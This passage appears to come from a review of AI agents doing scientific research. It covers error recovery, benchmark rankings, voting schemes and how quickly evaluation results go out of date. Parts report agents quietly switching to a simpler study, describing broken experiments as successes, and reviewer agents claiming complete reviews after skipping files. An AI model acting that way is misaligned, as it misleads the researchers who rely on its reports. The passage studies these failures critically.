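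Agents do sometimes repair their mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs, so they would probably have missed runs in which an agent repaired its only serious error. Even among these failures, there were 11 runs in which the human label marked an earlier mistake than the model's did, and in most of them the agent had fixed the earlier mistake and failed because of another one.

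Two other studies cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues come closer to a general answer, though neither covers scientific work. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, placed agents in 2,250 desktop situations where something had already gone wrong, and the best result for recognising the error was 44%. Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs and found that agents seldom noticed their own errors and that many never recovered after the first one.

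Repairing one fault is not always enough, because in 34 of the 95 failed runs a second, unrelated fault also contributed. Some failures had little to do with the agents' reasoning. In one collection of 58 runs, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the lead agent, and in 25 of those the scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

### Sound, contaminated or failed

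Wang, Wen and colleagues model recovery by classing a run as sound, failed or *contaminated*, meaning it contains an error but can still recover. At each step, there was a 3% chance of a new error, a 5% chance that an existing error became fatal and a 25% chance that it was repaired.

With these numbers, a contaminated run has a 30% chance of leaving that state at each step, and five times out of six it leaves because the error is repaired. Only one error in six is fatal, so a 3% error rate does about as much damage as a 0.5% rate would without repairs. The table shows the state of runs after 100 steps at this repair rate and two lower ones.

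| Chance of repair per step | Sound | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 5% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

Repair also makes the surviving runs more trustworthy. Without it, more than half of the runs that haven't failed contain a hidden error, compared with about 9% at the highest repair rate. But assuming a constant repair rate is optimistic, because an agent may be less likely to question a wrong belief after building five steps on it.

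### Evidence that agents ignore

*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a scientific task in which they could buy more evidence. It simulated 20 biobanks, which are collections of genetic and health data from large populations. Each had 54,000 people and its own hidden causes of heart disease. The agent has to work out which of 2,941 proteins drive the disease, and whether a drug should block or boost each one. It can run any analysis it likes. In two of the three budget conditions, it can also buy virtual experiments, such as a *knockdown*, which reduces one protein and measures the effect over five years.

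Claude Opus 5 averaged 40.0 points out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 35.4. Each found 64% of the true causes on average, so both could do the basic analyses.

Agents usually read the experimental results they received. In 124 of the 143 attempts with at least one result, the agent's later code referred to it, and in 84 the agent changed its conclusion. In 16 of the other 19, the agent had ordered the experiment in the same turn as its final answer, so the attempt ended before the result arrived. Smaller models sometimes ignored clear results. Three named a total of 25 proteins as causes after their own knockdown experiments had shown no effect.

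The two leading agents spent more than 90% of the largest budget, but their average scores were only about a tenth of a point higher than with no experiments. They did not find a larger share of the true causes. Margolis and colleagues think most of the remaining errors involved proteins the agents had never considered, and experiments like these can only catch errors in things the agent thinks to test. In 15 of the 20 simulated biobanks, for example, one cause acted mainly over several years, and no agent ever tested it.

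Each biobank also contained a protein that does not cause the disease. It improves heart scans but shortens people's lives. Opus 5 named it as a cause in 44 of 60 attempts. In 30 of those, it also warned that treatment would worsen survival, so it had detected a problem but kept the protein on its list. Li and Ho described the same pattern in GeneBench. The mistake is understandable here, because knocking down this protein does change the measured outcomes.

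### Changing the study until it works

Agents can also avoid a difficulty by doing a different study without saying so. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and colleagues (2026) tried to take four machine-learning ideas from proposal to published paper. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three of the four attempts failed.

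One plan called for a new method that searches a tree of possible actions. When training kept running out of time, the agent switched to a much simpler standard method, which could not test the idea. In another project, a single mistake in the baseline method led the agent to give up the main idea.

The agents then described failures as successes. They reported an average error of exactly zero and a placeholder reward signal, both signs of a broken experiment, as "successful hypothesis validation". One agent went on to test its hypothesis even though the comparison method was performing 95% below its established level. These reports are more misleading than the claims of completion in FrontierChallenge, many of which could have meant only that the files were ready.

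Trehan and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them less sceptical of their own results, but they didn't test this. They used models from 2025 and didn't count how often each problem occurred. The one successful project analysed existing models' answers and needed no training, so its errors were easier to repair. The team chose the project's idea and toned down some of the claims before it became a paper at a conference for research by AI systems.

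As models improve, some of these mistakes will probably disappear sooner than others. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compares 15 models on data analysis in five fields. Larger models made fewer errors in defining the scope of a problem and choosing its variables, which is where the bird study went wrong. Errors in later reasoning, including the final conclusion, persisted in larger models.

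### A second reader

When evidence of an error is already in the record, the obvious remedy is to have a second reader check it. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge model with access to the ignored evidence could have addressed the error in 70 of their 95 runs. A written statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have done so in 64, and checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages before acting on them could have helped in 41.

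Restoring a saved copy of the agent's work is less useful. It would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

The team didn't rerun the tasks with the checks in place, so all these figures are a model's estimates of what might have worked. Real judges may do much worse. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in under a third of the runs. The two results are compatible, because a judge can sometimes stop a bad run without finding where it started to go wrong, but 70 out of 95 looks like an upper limit.

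Errors can also go uncaught because a reviewer doesn't read everything it was asked to check. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In four-fifths of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. Trehan and colleagues recommend judging results from raw data and logs rather than from a model's account of them, which would at least make such omissions easier to see.

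### Splitting the work and voting

A different approach is to make each step so small that simple repetition can catch the errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. If a single agent made one error per 1,000 moves and never corrected any, its chance of finishing without an error would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶.

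MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which sees only the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new positions. The system keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

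The team required a lead of three votes. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is also about 99.9%. At 99% accuracy per answer, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million steps, and the chance of solving the puzzle drops to 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task needs few extra votes per step.

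Voting would be impractical without splitting the task. If each agent had to make 10,000 moves in a row, hardly any would return a list without a mistake, and the system would need several matching lists to decide. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole job would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. When the team ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced such shared errors by throwing out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

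Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The team put a known strategy in the prompt, so the steps are fixed in advance. A few numbers describe the whole situation, and each step has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. In a research project, the agent first has to decide what the steps are, and two good answers may look different. Meyerson and colleagues leave the choice of strategy and most of the problem of finding the steps to later work. They do report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also divided up the task.

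Voting also increases errors when the most common answer is wrong. If four out of five agents took "first date" to mean the date of the first egg, voting until one answer led by three votes would choose the wrong column 98% of the time.

### Voting across different models

One model could correct another if the two made different mistakes, but *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found too little variety for this among models from different companies. The team wrote 1,125 questions based on research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and used them to compare GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four models tended to do well and badly on the same topics. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.8.

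Voting can still help when models' scores are highly correlated, because two models can both find a topic difficult but fail on different questions, or give different wrong answers to the same one. It is less useful when they make the same mistake, as these models often did. On four of 22 questions about how to make metal-organic frameworks, a type of porous crystal, all four models made the same mistake, so no vote among them could score above 82%. Song and colleagues suspect that similar training data is responsible, and conclude that voting across companies may not help much on the hardest questions. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may share more or fewer mistakes.

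Bringing in separate evidence may help more than adding voters. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini (2026) of AI systems that approve payments. Every reliable way to fool these systems worked through a source of information they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. In the bird study, ten models reading the same column heading would be little better than one, but the notes that came with the data would settle the question.

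### How much guidance does an agent need?

A scientist could also make the difficult choices and leave the agent to carry them out. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by giving agents the same 60 research projects from 11 fields with different amounts of guidance. The data, required outputs and scoring stayed the same.

| What the agent receives | Average of 18 agents | GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting |
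|---|---|---|
| The full method, with steps and settings | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Only the general method | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Only the goal and the data | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| The goal, the data and some irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Full guidance nearly doubled the average score, from 26.6 to 50.9. Telling the agents which method to use accounted for only 2.5 points of that gain, and the detailed procedure accounted for the rest, about 90%. The best agent did no better when it was told the method than when it had to choose one. The agents' main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a method into a series of correct steps.

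Agents also used the most tokens when they were told which method to use but not given the details, 59% more than with full instructions and more than when they were free to choose. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because the agents had to follow a set direction while working out all the missing steps.

Some of the advantage of full guidance may come from the scoring. An agent that follows the reference procedure is likely to get close to the reference result, while one that makes other defensible choices could lose points. Even with full guidance, agents averaged only about half the available points, so a detailed plan doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. Writing such a plan is also a large part of the scientist's job, which limits how much work providing one can save.

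### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger remedy in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Margolis and colleagues mention another OpenAI proof in Lean, which shows that the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time.

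Such a proof can depend on a very long chain of steps, and one false step can ruin it. But the share of accepted steps that are wrong, from the earlier formula for checks and retries, is practically zero. A model can make thousands of failed attempts without harming the result, because none of them gets into the finished proof. A longer chain therefore takes more time and computing, but is hardly more likely to give a wrong result.

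Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People still have to do that, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

### Why most of science has no such checker

An empirical study starts from claims about the world that no set of axioms contains. Lean could verify that the slope in the bird study follows from the numbers in the table, but not that those numbers are laying dates. Tests of the program would have the same limit, and so would rerunning it on a clean computer, which the evaluators do in PaperBenchX. The program would pass even though the conclusion was unsupported.

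Margolis and colleagues simulated their biobanks because, with a real biobank, nobody has a complete list of the proteins that cause a disease to check an agent's answer against. A protein may be associated with a disease without causing it, because a third factor affects both, because the disease changes the protein, or because of how people joined the study. Finding out which explanation is right usually takes another experiment.

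Experiments are the closest thing empirical science has to a proof checker, but they are slower and less certain. In DrugTargetWorld, knocking down a protein that plays no part in the disease returns exactly zero, with one planted exception. But real measurements are noisy, so some wrong ideas pass. If one in twenty accepted results is wrong, a chain of ten has about a 60% chance of containing no errors, no matter how many attempts the agent makes at each step.

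An agent can correct itself often when a project has a quick, clear measurement, like the glowing protein in OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks. When there is none, researchers can sometimes plant a known answer in real data. Astronomers added artificial planet signals to Kepler telescope data to see how many their software would find. Margolis and colleagues plan to do the same with real biobanks, adding known protein effects along with proteins that only appear to matter. Missing the planted effects or accepting the false ones would show that an agent's method is unreliable. An agent that passes could still be wrong about a real protein, because the test covers only the planted answers.

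## Which models have done best, and how long do such results last?

Developers have already replaced most of the models in these tests, so a claim about the best one needs a date. The table lists the top model on each of eight workflow tests and the best model from another company. The dates in the last four rows are based on the models' release dates.

| Test | Leading model | What the score counts | Score | Best from another company | Date of results |
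|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstaBench | Claude Opus 4.7 in ReAct | Average of four categories | 58.0% | GPT-5.5 in ReAct, 52.9% | April 2026 |
| GeneBench-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Attempts with every result right | 31.5% | Claude Opus 4.8, 16.0% | June 2026 |
| LifeSciBench | GPT-Rosalind with web browsing | Answers with at least 70% of the points | 36.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23.6% | June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | Attempts that pass | 64.6% | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, 30.0% | September 2026 |
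| FrontierChallenge | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Tasks with at least 99.9 points out of 100 | 20.6% | Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, 20.6% | Second half of 2026 |
| SciWorkBench | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Average points out of 100 | 57.4 | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, 57.3 | Second half of 2026 |
| PaperBenchX | GPT-6 Astra | Reproductions with more than 90% of the marks | 14.0% | Claude Fable 5.1, 12.9% | Autumn 2026 |
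| ARE-bench | GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | Requests with every item right | 66.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, 56.9% | Autumn 2026 |

OpenAI's models come first in seven of the eight rows, but that count overstates their lead. OpenAI built GeneBench-Pro and LifeSciBench, and it reported GPT-6 Astra's Terminal-Bench-Science score itself. On FrontierChallenge, SciWorkBench and PaperBenchX, the runner-up is at most 1.1 points behind. On the seventh, ARE-bench, the top two models ran in different scaffolds. A Claude model leads only on AstaBench, which has the oldest results.

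Timing also explains much of the variety in the second column, because no team has run one model on all eight tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 can be compared more fairly, since they were current at the same time and were both run on several of the tests, and neither was the better research agent in general. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on FrontierChallenge, PaperBenchX and, by a tenth of a point, SciWorkBench. Opus 5 did better in the first Terminal-Bench-Science results and on DrugTargetWorld, the test with simulated biobanks.

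The table doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions.

### Terminal-Bench-Science

The Terminal-Bench team, led by researchers at Stanford University, released version 0.1 of its science benchmark in August 2026. The benchmark has 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, such as reconstructing an image, calibrating a sensor, fitting a model or proving a theorem. For each task, the agent has to produce an analysis, simulation, proof or dataset, and a test written for that task checks it. The score, called the *resolution rate*, is the share of attempts that pass.

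Scientists proposed 920 tasks. Reviewers approved 464, contributors submitted 386 for detailed review, and 70 made it into the release. One reviewer checked that the science was valid and realistic, another inspected the grading, and a third did a final quality check. The reviewers also rejected tasks that frontier models could solve easily.

Nine models tried every task three times:

| Model | Scaffold | Resolution rate |
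|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 8.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 8.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 7.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 3.3% |

Grok 4.6 tied for first place on FrontierChallenge but solved less than a quarter as many tasks as Opus 5 here. It ran in a different scaffold in each test, which may explain part of the difference.

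Running the benchmark cost about $7,000 with Opus 5 (about $230 per percentage point scored), $4,200 with GPT-5.6 Sol ($190) and $14,200 with Fable 5 ($660). Fable 5 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and used about a quarter fewer tokens, but each token cost more than four times as much. A laboratory with a fixed budget might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second, especially if failed attempts are easy to recognise and repeat.

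The ranking also changes between fields. Opus 5 had the highest score of the three leading models in every field except the mathematical sciences, where Fable 5 led with 33.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 31.4%. In the engineering sciences, Grok 4.6 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol for second place at 14.8% and cost less. The samples are small, however. With three attempts per task, the mathematics scores would be consistent with 17 and 16 successes out of 51 attempts, a difference of one.

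Opus 5 led for about a month. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 64.6%, more than twice as much.

### How many tasks does a ranking need?

If the tasks in a benchmark are a random sample of the work that matters, the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

FrontierChallenge has 97 tasks, so a pass rate of about 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%, which includes the scores of several lower-ranked models.

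Comparing two models on the same tasks is a little easier, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails help show which is better. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 20 FrontierChallenge tasks and Opus 5 passed 17. Suppose both passed the same 14 tasks, so that GPT-5.6 Sol alone passed six and Opus 5 alone passed three. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

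Reliably telling a model with a true pass rate of 20% from one with 25% would take about 1,100 tasks per model if the two models attempted different tasks. It would take fewer if they attempted the same ones, but probably still more than any whole-workflow test in the table has. Such tasks seem to take a lot of work to make, since 850 proposals for Terminal-Bench-Science were discarded.

Terminal-Bench-Science has 210 attempts per model, but these include repeats of each task, which add less information than new tasks would. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of Opus 5's 30.0% would be 3.2 points. If the model always passed or always failed a given task, the repeats would add nothing, and the standard error would be 5.5 points. The actual figure is somewhere between, so Opus 5's lead of 7.6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol may have been partly or even entirely luck. GPT-6 Astra's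 later lead of more than 34 points is far too large to be luck.

### When the setup decides the ranking

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its setup. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7% on GeneBench-Pro, below the 4.9% of GPT-5.2, a much older model. A researcher who left reasoning off to save money could conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse.

The effects of several such choices can multiply, as errors do in a chain. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give an example using SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. They start from Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.8% of the problems in a strong setup, and calculate that nine changes for the worse, including older models, no tools and a poorer scaffold, would lower the score to 9.9%. This figure is only illustrative. Only three of the nine losses come from results on that benchmark,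 and those three also involve a change of model. They estimated the other six from related experiments and treated all nine as independent. But even if each of the nine changes removed only a tenth of the remaining performance, together they would remove 61% of the original performance.

Changing the scaffold can also reverse a ranking. On SciWorkBench, GLM-5.3 Flash beat Gemini 3.5 Flash when both ran in Claude Code but lost to it when both ran in Codex. Terminal-Bench-Science ran GPT models in OpenAI's scaffold, Claude models in Anthropic's and Grok in its own, which is how many customers would use them. It ran Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 in Anthropic's scaffold, so their low scores may partly reflect a poor match with that scaffold.

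A strict judge model can lower every model's score without changing the ranking, but the ranking changes when the judge is stricter with some models than with others. Terminal-Bench-Science avoids this problem by grading with tests instead.

### Tests built to be hard

Terminal-Bench-Science used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to set the difficulty of its first release. This keeps the test useful for longer, but it also makes those two models score lower than they would on an ordinary sample of scientific work and exaggerates the progress of later models.

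Suppose two equally good models attempt 200 tasks. Both can solve 50 of them, only the first can solve another 50, only the second can solve another 50, and neither can solve the rest. If reviewers keep only the 100 tasks that the first model fails, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%, even though the second is no better overall.

Terminal-Bench-Science selected its tasks much less strictly, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still solved some of them. GPT-6 Astra's jump from 22.4% to 64.6% is too big to attribute to selection alone without other evidence, but the improvement would probably have been smaller on an ordinary set of tasks. GeneBench-Pro has a similar bias, because Li and Ho redesigned many of its problems after seeing how models did on the first version.

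The Terminal-Bench team plans regular releases that add tasks, remove those that agents have mastered, and reset the difficulty using the strongest models of the day. It was already working on version 0.2 when it published the first results. A model could improve between the two versions and still score lower. To allow comparison, the team gives each task its own version number and lets researchers regrade or rerun old attempts.

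### BixBench and its successor

BixBench was a difficult test for only a short time. Mitchener and colleagues released it in early 2025 and based its questions on more than 50 real analyses of biological data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best models then available, but the better of the two answered 17% of the open questions correctly, and neither did better than random guessing on a multiple-choice version. By June 2026, when OpenAI published LifeSciBench, Liu, Ho and colleagues considered BixBench mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to the maximum to show which model was better.

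So a test that seemed to show a basic inability in early 2025 was nearly saturated about 15 months later. *BixBench3* (August 2026) sets tasks that are much closer to a complete study. The agent gets a research objective, the raw data from a published biology paper and guidance on the methods, and has to build the whole analysis. The benchmark's 20 studies cover 17 kinds of laboratory measurement and include 138 graded products in total.

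Judging by BixBench's history, an early score of 14% or 20% on a newer test is little guide to how long the test will stay difficult. BixBench's questions covered separate analyses, so results on them don't show that agents had learned to carry out studies by June 2026. The agent in BixBench3 still receives guidance on its methods, so even a perfect score there wouldn't measure whether it can choose the question and plan the work.

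### Results that nobody can repeat

A score becomes less relevant when newer models are released, and it can become impossible to check once the tested model is withdrawn. Withdrawing a judge model, which grades the answers, causes a similar problem, as Ai2 found with AstaBench.

Even when a model is still available, its name may not identify what a researcher tested. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, notes that requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could go to Opus 4.8 instead. The name "ChatGPT" is even less precise, because OpenAI has offered many different models under it. Of the 40 language model evaluations Iacono examined, only seven gave a dated version or an equally exact identifier.

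The scaffold, the software around the model, also changes, and a better one can raise the same model's score, as it did for Apodex 1.1. Rerunning an old test with the same model and a current scaffold might therefore produce a better score, and it would be hard to tell how much of the old result was due to the model and how much to the scaffold.

### How old is the evidence when it appears?

Iacono's 40 studies appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study came out. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review.

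Publishing quickly after acceptance didn't do much to keep results current. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, but the newest model in it was already about 287 days old. Preprints can also be out of date. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor, but only three studies clearly repeated any of the work with a newer model.

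Iacono chose the studies to cover many subjects and kinds of publication, so 281 days is not an estimate for the whole field. No second person checked the selection. Iacono did the work in two days. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helped find studies, calculate and write, but Iacono opened the sources and made the coding decisions. The measure also makes the studies look more up to date than they are, because it uses the newest model in each one even if most of the results come from older models.

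Gringras and Salahshoor looked at far more papers and measured how much less capable the tested models were than the best one available at the time. They used a DeepSeek model to sort 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026, and found 18,574 papers that tested a named language model in an applied field such as medicine, law, education or scientific reasoning. They compared the models using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0.

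In the typical paper among the 12,668 scored, the best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The gap to the frontier grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. In late 2025 and early 2026, the most common main model in these papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Fewer than one in five papers with readable full text gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication when they had no better information. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a usable date, the gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may have come from more careful researchers, or the assumed dates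 may exaggerate the gap in the rest. The gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at about 3 points, and largest in education, at nearly 13.

### How much of the gap comes from peer review?

Peer review delays would explain only about a quarter of the gap, according to the abstract of *Frontier Lag*. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes how findings are partly out of date when they appear because studies take time to run, write up and review.

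The paper's own results section no longer supports that split. It might seem possible to take the gap of 14.84 points at publication, subtract the 10.45 points at the assumed test date, and blame the remaining 4.39 points on delay. But the two figures rest on different assumptions about dates and on slightly different sets of papers. Gringras and Salahshoor conclude that they can't calculate peer review's share this way. (The abstract also gives 10.85 points for the median gap, where the results give 10.45.)

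Delay after testing can't fully explain the gap, because the figures show that the typical paper tested models that were already behind the frontier. Cost is a plausible reason. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that testing a frontier model at a high reasoning setting can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as testing a smaller model from the same company, but they don't measure how much this affected researchers' choice of models.

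The most recent scores usually come from the companies that make the models, as with GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, argues in the Axios article that outside studies are needed because the only other checks are inside those companies. Readers may have to choose between a current score from the developer and an older one from someone with less reason to favour the model.

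Old results are most misleading when readers can't tell how old they are. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than about the model tested. If an agent failed to carry out a study in 2024, that remains true of that agent, but the claim that "AI can't carry out this kind of study" may have become false before the paper was published.

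### METR's November 2026 estimate

A delay of 281 days matters because models change quickly. The best-known estimate of how quickly comes from METR's time horizons, which Ord used for his half-life model. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

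If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double about two and a half times in 281 days. So if the newest model in a study was at the frontier when it came out, the best models would have a time horizon about six times as long by the time the study appeared. The factor is 12 for the 395 days of the typical journal article and 1.4 for the 56 days of the typical preprint.

Ord's original formula turns this into a rough forecast of benchmark scores. If the hazard rate is constant, then each time the time horizon doubles, the new success rate is the square root of the old one. If the best model's success rate is 20%, it would rise to 45% after one doubling, 67% after two and 82% after three, all in less than a year. Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard rate, and progress on any one test comes in jumps. The formula predicts that going from 30.0% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science would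 take about five months, but GPT-6 Astra reached the higher score after about one.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It remains untested whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make the doubling time wrong too.

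Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of time horizon are much easier than others, so a sixfold increase in time horizon doesn't mean a sixfold increase in ability.

The larger doubt is whether results in software carry over to science. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically and train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check, which includes much of a scientist's work after a program has run.

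METR's newer tasks show some of this difference. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this work as well. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

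A complete study requires programming as well as choosing a column and interpreting the final results. Agents may keep improving at programming at roughly the rate METR measured, but improve more slowly at the other steps. If so, how often they finish a study will depend increasingly on the steps they do worst.

### What ages fast and what ages slowly

Scores, rankings and claims about what AI can or can't do are among the first results to go out of date. Iacono proposes treating them as doubtful after every major new model or change of scaffold. Costs and refusals can change even sooner, because a company can alter prices or safeguards without releasing a new model.

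The gap between step score and full completion has persisted across several generations of models. It appeared with Asta Panda on AstaBench in 2025, and again a year later with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierChallenge and GPT-6.1 Sol on ARE-bench. These tests differ too much to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. It can still change quickly, because it has to close as the step score approaches 100%.

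Failure patterns seem to last longer than scores, though not always. GPT-5.4 detected evidence of a problem on GeneBench but failed to act on it, and Claude Opus 5, a later model from another company, did the same on DrugTargetWorld. Self-conditioning, however, disappeared from the Qwen3 models as soon as they could reason before answering, so changing how a model is run can remove a failure pattern.

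Findings about people may last even longer, but they also depend partly on the model. For instance, novices in a laboratory will probably keep learning from videos, but the 2025 trial's finding of no clear benefit from language models may not hold for later models.

Iacono suggests retesting a few representative failures when a new model appears, which can show whether a failure pattern still exists without rerunning a whole benchmark. For the bird study, that could mean giving the new agent the same table and notes and seeing which column it picks.
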